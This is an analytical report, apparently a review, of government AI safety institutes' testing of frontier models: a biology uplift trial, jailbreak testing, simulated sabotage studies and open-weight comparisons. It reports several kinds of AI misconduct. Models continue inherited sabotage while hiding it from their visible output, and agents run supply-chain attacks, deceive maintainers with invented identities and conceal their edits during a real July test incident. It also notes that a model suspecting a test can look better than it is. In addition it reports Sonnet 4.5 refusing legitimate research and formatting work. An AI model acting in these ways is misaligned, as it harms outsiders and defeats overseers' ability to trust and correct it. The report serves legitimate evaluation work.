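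The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 used the internet alone, and 77 used the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, they worked independently on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

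| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which four people managed with models and five without. The confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting success by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

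Other measures favoured the models. People who had them grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Together, the results are good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but a modest effect remains quite likely.

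### Why high scores did not bring laboratory success

By 2025 the best models scored well above specialists on UK AISI's biology questions, and Hong and colleagues had chosen their models partly for high scores on similar tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models did better on computer-based work than an internet-only group, and even better than experts. The laboratory trial's low statistical power may explain some of the conflict between its results and these, but the participants' experience suggests other causes.

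Laboratory work also takes practical skills that are hard to convey in text, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with access to models came to see them as less useful, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

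Novices also struggled to recognise bad advice from the models, which often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. The model group requested materials sooner than the internet group but got the request right about equally often. UK AISI's automated tests of plasmid design had found a similar weakness. These tests of a particular step were a better guide to laboratory uplift than a general biology score, which was a poor one.

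The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This result fits poorly with UK AISI's internal observation, though the estimate is too imprecise to refute it.

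The models are also old now. Participants began in June 2025 with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only on the 28th of the 39 working days. Newer models should make fewer sequence errors and interpret photographs better, which would help where these novices had trouble, but they might help less with manual skill. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate even for models of that time, and it offers little reassurance about models of late 2026.

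### Calibrating faster tests

The trial's laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models. The four persuasion experiments of 2026 took seven months to run, not counting the follow-up. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, notes that such studies can take months to plan and run. An institute that receives a model a few weeks before launch can rarely finish a trial in time to influence the release.

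Trials are therefore most useful for calibrating faster tests. Researchers can put the same models through a trial and an automated test to learn how much uplift goes with a given score, then run only the automated test on the next model. The persuasion research suggests how this could work. Across 13 groups of people and models, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and software can count the claims in a new model's conversations within hours.

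Such a shortcut can fail when the outcome changes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that information-dense conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action, so a count of claims might predict behaviour badly even if it predicts opinions well. In biology, researchers have barely begun to establish how uplift rises with benchmark scores, and one large trial covering one generation of models and one kind of user is too little to settle it. Active Site plans to repeat its trial as models and users' skills change, and wants to extend the method to people with more training. Repeated trials would also help developers whose risk frameworks set biology thresholds by how much a model helps a novice, because they cannot tell from a benchmark score alone when a model has crossed one.

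## Tests of safeguards and of how models behave unprompted

A dangerous ability matters less if nobody can access it and the model never uses it unprompted. The institutes therefore attack a model's safeguards to see whether they hold. They also put the model in situations where it could break the rules, without asking it to, and watch what it does.

### Attacking the safeguards

Testers can attack all of a product's safeguards together, as a criminal would have to, or only one of them, which better shows the developer what to fix. For example, the jailbreak scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover only the model's own refusals, with the filters off.

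UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests. That time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, and some companies protected their models better than others.

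The specialists eventually got past every model's safeguards, so a pass-or-fail test would have given every model the same result. The time they took shows which models are harder to break, and safeguards that take experts several hours to defeat should deter a casual attacker. But that time depends on who the experts are and what they have learned from earlier attacks. It also measures only how long it takes to find a jailbreak, and someone who gets a working one from its discoverer needs almost no time.

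Automation makes hours of human work a less reliable measure of how strong safeguards are. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does most of the searching for jailbreaks, testers also need to report how many attempts it made and what they cost. OpenAI already does something similar in its own tests, giving an attacking program a fixed number of attempts and counting the model as successful only if it resists all of them.

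The institutes' attacks are useful to developers mainly because the institutes explain them. By September 2025, UK AISI had ongoing voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, and Anthropic had changed its defences in response to government testers' findings. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists cyber tasks and agent behaviour among the areas where companies have used the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

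A fix may stop the reported attack but not a close variant. OpenAI reruns known jailbreaks on each new model to check that old weaknesses have not returned. For Astra, it also took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that was not used in the training, and Astra still refused at high rates. This suggests that Astra had learned more than a list of known attacks, but the attacks came from OpenAI's own programs, and an outside specialist might devise attacks that those programs did not produce.

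Filters and account controls do little for open-weight models, since users can run them on their own computers. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI tested this method on open-weight protein models in October 2026. It found the method effective, but warned that further training might restore what the developer had left out.

### Building a simulated workplace

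The models that cheated in UK AISI's cyber tests broke rules unprompted, but staff came across this while measuring something else. To study such behaviour directly, the institute simulates a job in which the model is a research assistant at an AI company, working on tasks meant to make other models safer. Companies already use models for this kind of work, and a model that secretly weakened a safeguard or corrupted some training data could make its successors more dangerous.

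In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built the simulation on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one language model, the evaluator, simulates the environment of the model being tested. The evaluator writes the tested model's instructions and sends it messages as the tested model's human colleague. When the tested model runs a command, the evaluator makes up a plausible result, and the command never reaches a real system.

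Each scenario combines four choices:

- the aim of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself
- the task, such as writing training examples or summarising results
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the model works alone or with a user

By changing one of these at a time, the researchers can see what affects the model's behaviour.

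Another language model then grades the record, using notes on what good work, poor work and sabotage would look like in that scenario. Grading is difficult because sabotage can look like an honest mistake. In the 2025 tests the grader flagged a small share of runs, and staff read a sample of them. All the runs they read were false alarms, and in most of them the model had a reasonable justification for an imperfect choice. Reading flagged runs can identify false alarms but cannot reveal sabotage that the grader missed. Souly and colleagues had no confirmed case of sabotage to use in tuning the grader.

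The evaluator can also go back to an earlier point and try another approach, for instance if the model refuses or says it is being tested. One run can therefore have several branches, and the reported rates depend on how researchers count them. Suppose a model mentions testing in one of three branches, but not in the last. The run scores 1 if a mention in any branch counts, 0 if only the last branch counts, and one-third if researchers average all three.

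### Would a model sabotage safety research?

In November 2025, UK AISI reported in *Investigating models for misalignment* that it had found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The full case study reports the same result for GPT-5.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the work. For example, they objected to research that would reduce a model's autonomy, or said that they should not help train themselves. Self-preservation does not seem to have been the main reason, because they refused about as often when the research concerned a different model. Outside the simulation, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help a UK AISI researcher format descriptions of the test scenarios, because the research involved deception.

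An open refusal is much less dangerous than hidden sabotage, since the user knows the work has not been done. But refusals also make the test less informative, because a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it.

The next round avoided most of this problem. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported tests of four newer Claude models in 297 scenarios. The two most recent, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused, and AISI again found no spontaneous sabotage in any of the four.

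UK AISI also added a harder test, in which researchers used a separate model to write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, then presented it to the tested model as its own earlier work. A well-behaved model should point out the problem and correct it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 never did.

Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. The researchers looked at cases in which the inherited work included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. In 65% of Mythos Preview's cases, its private reasoning discussed sabotage while its visible output presented the work as harmless, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI could not explain the difference. Few models will inherit unfinished sabotage in practice, though it could happen where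 several models share a project. It is also not known whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it.

### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

In UK AISI's next major behavioural test, a model did break the rules. The test followed real incidents in summer 2026, in which agents taking cyber tests attacked systems outside the exercise. Some attempted supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's programs rely on.

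Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute simulated the same kind of situation. Astra had to solve a difficult cyber exercise after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every system and person it encountered. UK AISI switched off the filters meant to block cyber misuse, so the results show what Astra tried to do, not what a customer's copy could have done.

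GPT-6 Astra wrote malicious code and offered it to a simulated open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It also invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made legitimate contributions first to win their trust. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra did such things more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The rate was 29.2% of simulations for Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026), and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a summary by the German consultancy ctsd.

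OpenAI's system card has lower figures from UK AISI's testing. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not specify whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% and 29.2% figures must come from different runs or different definitions of an attack.

The explicit instruction cut the rate 30-fold, which suggests that Astra mostly took the absence of a rule as permission. In a group of runs chosen as likely to produce violations, its written reasoning considered the limits of the exercise every time. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Clearer instructions would therefore help a great deal, but users can't list everything an agent must not do, and Astra broke even the explicit rule in two runs.

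OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. The company gave both models very hard cyber problems and planted a tempting target in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that Astra was better aligned, meaning that it more reliably acts as its developers intend. Both results can be true, because Astra may have learned not to attack test systems without learning to leave strangers' software alone. GPT-5.6 Sol was also fairly easy to improve on, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* had already reported that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. Without UK AISI's test, the public evidence on this kind of behaviour would have looked considerably better for Astra.

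### When the model suspects a test

Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has good reason to believe that no real people are involved, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a simulation. A model may also behave better when it thinks it is being tested, so a test can make it look better than it is.

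Recent models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. In the 2025 sabotage scenarios, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 17.1% of cases when it could reason before acting, and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. Apollo Research, a private evaluator whose results are in OpenAI's system card, found that Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. These figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend precisely. They also count only suspicions that a model puts into words. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, so such counts may become less complete.

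A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. Souly and colleagues found that models often mentioned a possible test and then carried on as if the situation were real. Anthropic has tried to measure the influence of this awareness more directly, using tools that read a model's internal activity. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that these tools linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit records for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that information to correct the results for the effect of awareness.

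UK AISI has responded mainly by making its simulations more realistic. Petri's evaluator sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools, so the institute copied the tools and working patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It then took ordinary tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code, ran them in the simulation and asked models to tell the simulated records from the real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios because the tasks were unusually sensitive, a problem that better imitation of the tools cannot fix. This problem would matter less if models were just as suspicious of equally sensitive real work.

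In one test, OpenAI used real tasks instead of invented ones. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced the final step of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra also showed signs of test awareness more often, in 9.6% of runs compared with 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had voiced such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the improvement, though researchers can only exclude tasks on which a model writes down its suspicions.

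*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the models' explanations of the July incident in UK AISI's own cyber tests. The researchers recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

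Good behaviour is harder to interpret. UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested in this situation. But the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### How much a clean result is worth

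A test with no failures can put a rough limit on how common a behaviour is. A model that misbehaves at a rate of about 3/n has only a 5% chance of completing n independent runs without a failure. If a model completed one run of each of UK AISI's 297 scenarios without misbehaving, that would be good evidence against a rate above about 1%. But a company that gave the model 10,000 similar tasks could still see up to about 100 acts of sabotage.

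Even that limit applies only to tasks like those in the test, and only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of escaping detection, or in response to a trigger that nobody tried. More runs of the same scenarios would not reveal this. UK AISI wants to search more actively for realistic situations in which models fail.

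A clean result is also more convincing if the same test has detected misbehaviour in another model. In one of Apollo's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so the test could clearly detect falsification. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo still declined to treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra was so often aware of being tested and the evaluation lasted only three days. UK AISI's test for spontaneous sabotage has not yet found sabotage by any model. The institute could find out how sensitive the test is by training a model to sabotage research and checking whether the grader flags the sabotage.

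## Tests made without the developer's help

An institute can download an open-weight model without anyone's permission and study it on its own computers for as long as it likes. Testers can read all of the model's written reasoning, retrain the model or remove its refusals, and the developer never sees their questions. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so downloading also lets the American and British institutes study models from companies that have no known access agreement with them.

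The drawback is that everyone else can download the model on the same day. After a bad test result, a developer can repair a commercial model's filters or withdraw the model, but it can't recall copies of an open one. Some companies leave a little time for testing by first launching a model as an online service. Z.ai, a Beijing company, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

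### Setting up a model without its makers

Testers who work without the developer's help also have to find the right settings themselves. Japan's AI Safety Institute learned how much this matters when it tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. For each flaw, the model writes attack code and submits it to a scoring tool, which runs the code and awards up to 16 points, with full marks if the attacker can run any program inside V8.

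GLM-5.3 at first averaged only 0.61 points, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. When the institute's staff read the records, they found that the model had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings, mostly affecting whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and its average rose to 8.34. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, adds that the institute could not tell how much each change had contributed. If the institute had published the first result, it would have greatly understated the model's hacking ability.

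CAISI tries to catch such faults by reproducing some of the developer's published scores before it trusts its own. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights to rented servers, used Z.ai's recommended settings and matched the company's results on a science test and a mathematics test. They also used a prompt from Z.ai, and the mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. But neither test requires the model to use tools over many steps, so this check could still miss a fault like the Japanese one.

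### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The American models led on almost every benchmark, and the best of them solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

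The differences in security were larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work, for example by sending users' passwords to an attacker. CAISI also reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

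In December, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%. In one mathematics competition, it scored 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%. CAISI found the model heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English.

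DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in spring 2026. DeepSeek reported results level with those of American models about two months old, whereas CAISI found the model closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI used different benchmarks, including some that DeepSeek had not reported and two that were not public, whose answers were less likely to have been in the model's training data.

By July the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2. The table gives CAISI's scores for it and DeepSeek V4 Pro beside three American models.

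| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 32% | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | not tested | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| Repairing public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 75% | 87% | 81% | 90% |
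| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| School mathematics competition (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% | 97% | 96% | 98% |

The models score almost the same on science and mathematics questions, partly because the tests have become too easy to show a difference between them. The gap remains in long tasks that require tools.

GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, and it withstood all the published hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. But it never refused to write exploits when the task had no obviously criminal purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

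### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their findings on 23 July 2026, a week after its launch and before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They ran only a few cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). On The Last Ones, a 32-step test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tests.

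The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate had a wide margin of error. UK AISI planned to test the model more fully once the weights were public. Moonshot later released them, as TechInformed noted, but UK AISI's blog had no follow-up by late October.

GLM-5.3 was a bigger step. In its assessment of 17 September, still the newest of a Chinese model on NIST's list in early December, CAISI found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, partly because it scored about 9.8 out of 16, or 61%, on ExploitBench. This isn't directly comparable with the 57% CAISI recorded for Claude Mythos Preview in July, because CAISI took GLM-5.3's best result from three attempts at each task, which raises the score. In the Japanese test, which allowed one attempt per task, GLM-5.3 achieved full control of V8 in seven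 of 41 tasks. The leading American models had managed 20 on average in the Kimi K3 comparison. GLM-5.3 could therefore do something that neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had shown they could do, though probably not as well as the best closed models.

### How to calculate a lag

Testers convert such scores into a lag by finding the earliest closed model that did about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, used 70 of the institute's short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. UK AISI estimated from these results, and from a five-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the short tasks,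 that leading open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The headline range for the lag is less certain than it looks. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model, so its lag on that test was probably longer than the headline range. UK AISI gave the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which would make them look slightly further behind than they are.

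CAISI's method combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability. It borrows a model from educational testing, Item Response Theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question at the same time. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success on any task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about 7% of the time. CAISI plots these abilities against release dates to see when American models reached the level of a new Chinese one.

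This gave a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because CAISI changed its benchmarks in between. The July list left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%. The lag also depends on the subject. For cyber ability alone, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, a lag of four months.

### How long governments have to prepare

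The lag gives defenders time to use closed models to find and repair weaknesses before an open model has the same dangerous ability. Once one does, anyone can use that ability without filters or account controls, and often for less money. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

If the 4-to-7-month lag had held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, a comparable open model would have appeared between August and November. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that such models "have now arrived" and reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic benefits from this conclusion because it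 competes with Z.ai and had restricted Mythos Preview, predicting that other models would catch up. The Japanese results only partly support the conclusion, because GLM-5.3 produced so few full exploits.

A government should not plan on having the whole lag to prepare. UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump of April 2026. The lag also starts at the closed model's release, when most organisations may not have access to it. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so a hospital outside that group could not use the model to check its own network. Testing also takes time. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, 31 days after the model's release, which is about a quarter of a four-month lag. Testing closed models before release lets officials start preparing before the lag begins.

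### The charge of national bias

CAISI is an American government body that compares American products with those of a rival, and its superiors want the American products to come out ahead. The center, now named CAISSI, is officially tasked with working for US dominance of international standards. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Staff could tilt a comparison without falsifying any numbers by choosing tasks that suit American models or by setting up the Chinese ones badly.

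CAISI has a fairly good defence of its choice of tasks. It said it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it published scores on which Chinese models drew level or won. Most of the benchmarks are public, as are the Chinese models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat much of the work. An important exception is PortBench, which is private. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 percentage points on PortBench but by 12 on the public SWE-Bench Verified. Chinese developers may have trained their models more heavily on public tests, or PortBench may happen to suit American models, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the tasks.

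Poor setup is a more serious worry, because American developers help CAISI test their models and Chinese developers do not. The Japanese results are reassuring. After correcting its settings, Japan's institute scored GLM-5.2 at 21.0% on ExploitBench, close to CAISI's 21.4%. It scored Opus 4.8 at 32.6%, compared with CAISI's 38.1%, but both ranked Opus 4.8 above GLM-5.2. CAISI also gave GLM-5.3 a higher score than the 8.70 points Z.ai reported, though CAISI's three attempts per task may explain the difference. A security agency can also have reasons to exaggerate a rival's hacking skill, as well as to belittle its products.

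Other testers broadly agree about capability. UK AISI used its own hacking tasks and matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model as CAISI did. Britain is a close American ally and works with CAISI, but it has less reason to promote American products. An evaluation covered in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind. The security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks, although Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the model broke instructions in other tests.

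CAISI's results have not always suited the White House either. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House argued that Chinese models trained on the outputs of American ones only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of GLM-5.1. Three months later, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in cyber ability, which is closer to Lebovic's view. CAISI also no longer found Chinese models more expensive. In 2025 an American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks.

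The comparisons of safeguards and political content are easier to criticise. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with their commercial filters on and the Chinese models without any, since people who run a model themselves would have none. This setup is realistic, but it measures the difference between closed and open products as much as the difference between American and Chinese ones. The political test covered only Chinese Communist Party narratives, so it could not show whether American models favour their own government's narratives.

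Good methods cannot settle the part of the charge that concerns what CAISI chooses to publish. NIST's list of the center's news includes several assessments of Chinese models, but no comparable assessment devoted to an American model since the joint test of o1 in December 2024. Yet by NIST's count, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The assessments of Chinese models include American models' scores for comparison, and the comparison usually favors the American models. Publishing equally full assessments of American models would let readers judge whether CAISI is as frank about their weaknesses.

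## What incidents during testing revealed

In July 2026, agents in one of UK AISI's cyber tests attacked and tried to deceive real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute was measuring the agents' ability, so it had not built a simulation to study their behaviour, and the agents were on the real internet.

### The test and the attacks

The exercise was a routine comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models across 122 runs. Each agent had to find a flag hidden in a simulated network. UK AISI ran the agents on isolated virtual machines but gave them open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as was then usual in its cyber tests. The institute already used finer controls on what an agent could reach in all its other evaluations.

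Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten runs went outside the exercise. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them in one long effort by a single agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5. This agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, then used several invented identities to press the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. The institute had not previously seen an agent target real people in this way.

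One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The most serious attempts failed. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting harm, though some actions had a limited effect. It acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

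The institute discovered the attacks on 28 July, when general security monitoring of its systems flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had started three days earlier, and no software was monitoring the agents as they worked. If the agent had not used Tor, the behaviour might have continued for longer.

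UK AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, with a 35-page technical report. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* called the report "admirably thorough". UK AISI had already told GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had approached.

### Mistakes in the setup

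Some of the causes lay in how the institute designed the tests. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. That doesn't fully explain the attacks, because agents also went outside the exercise in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Staff had not thought that models with alignment training needed to be told to leave outsiders alone, so they gave no such instruction. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough.

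The institute had some warning, because its study of cheating, published a week before the alert, included an attempted attack by an agent with an unsolvable task and an open connection. In March it had also released a test of whether agents can break out of a sandbox, but the July agents never tried to and instead used the internet access that staff had given them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier cited the incident as an example of what he calls "genie behavior" (Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). The name fits an agent that completes a task by means the user would never have accepted. UK AISI likewise concluded that the agent deceived people to finish its task without being instructed to deceive anyone.

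### The pause and the return to work

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring that could block an agent, and tests designed on the assumption that a capable model might exceed its remit. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly said that detecting a problem after the event would not be enough, in a statement quoted in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026).

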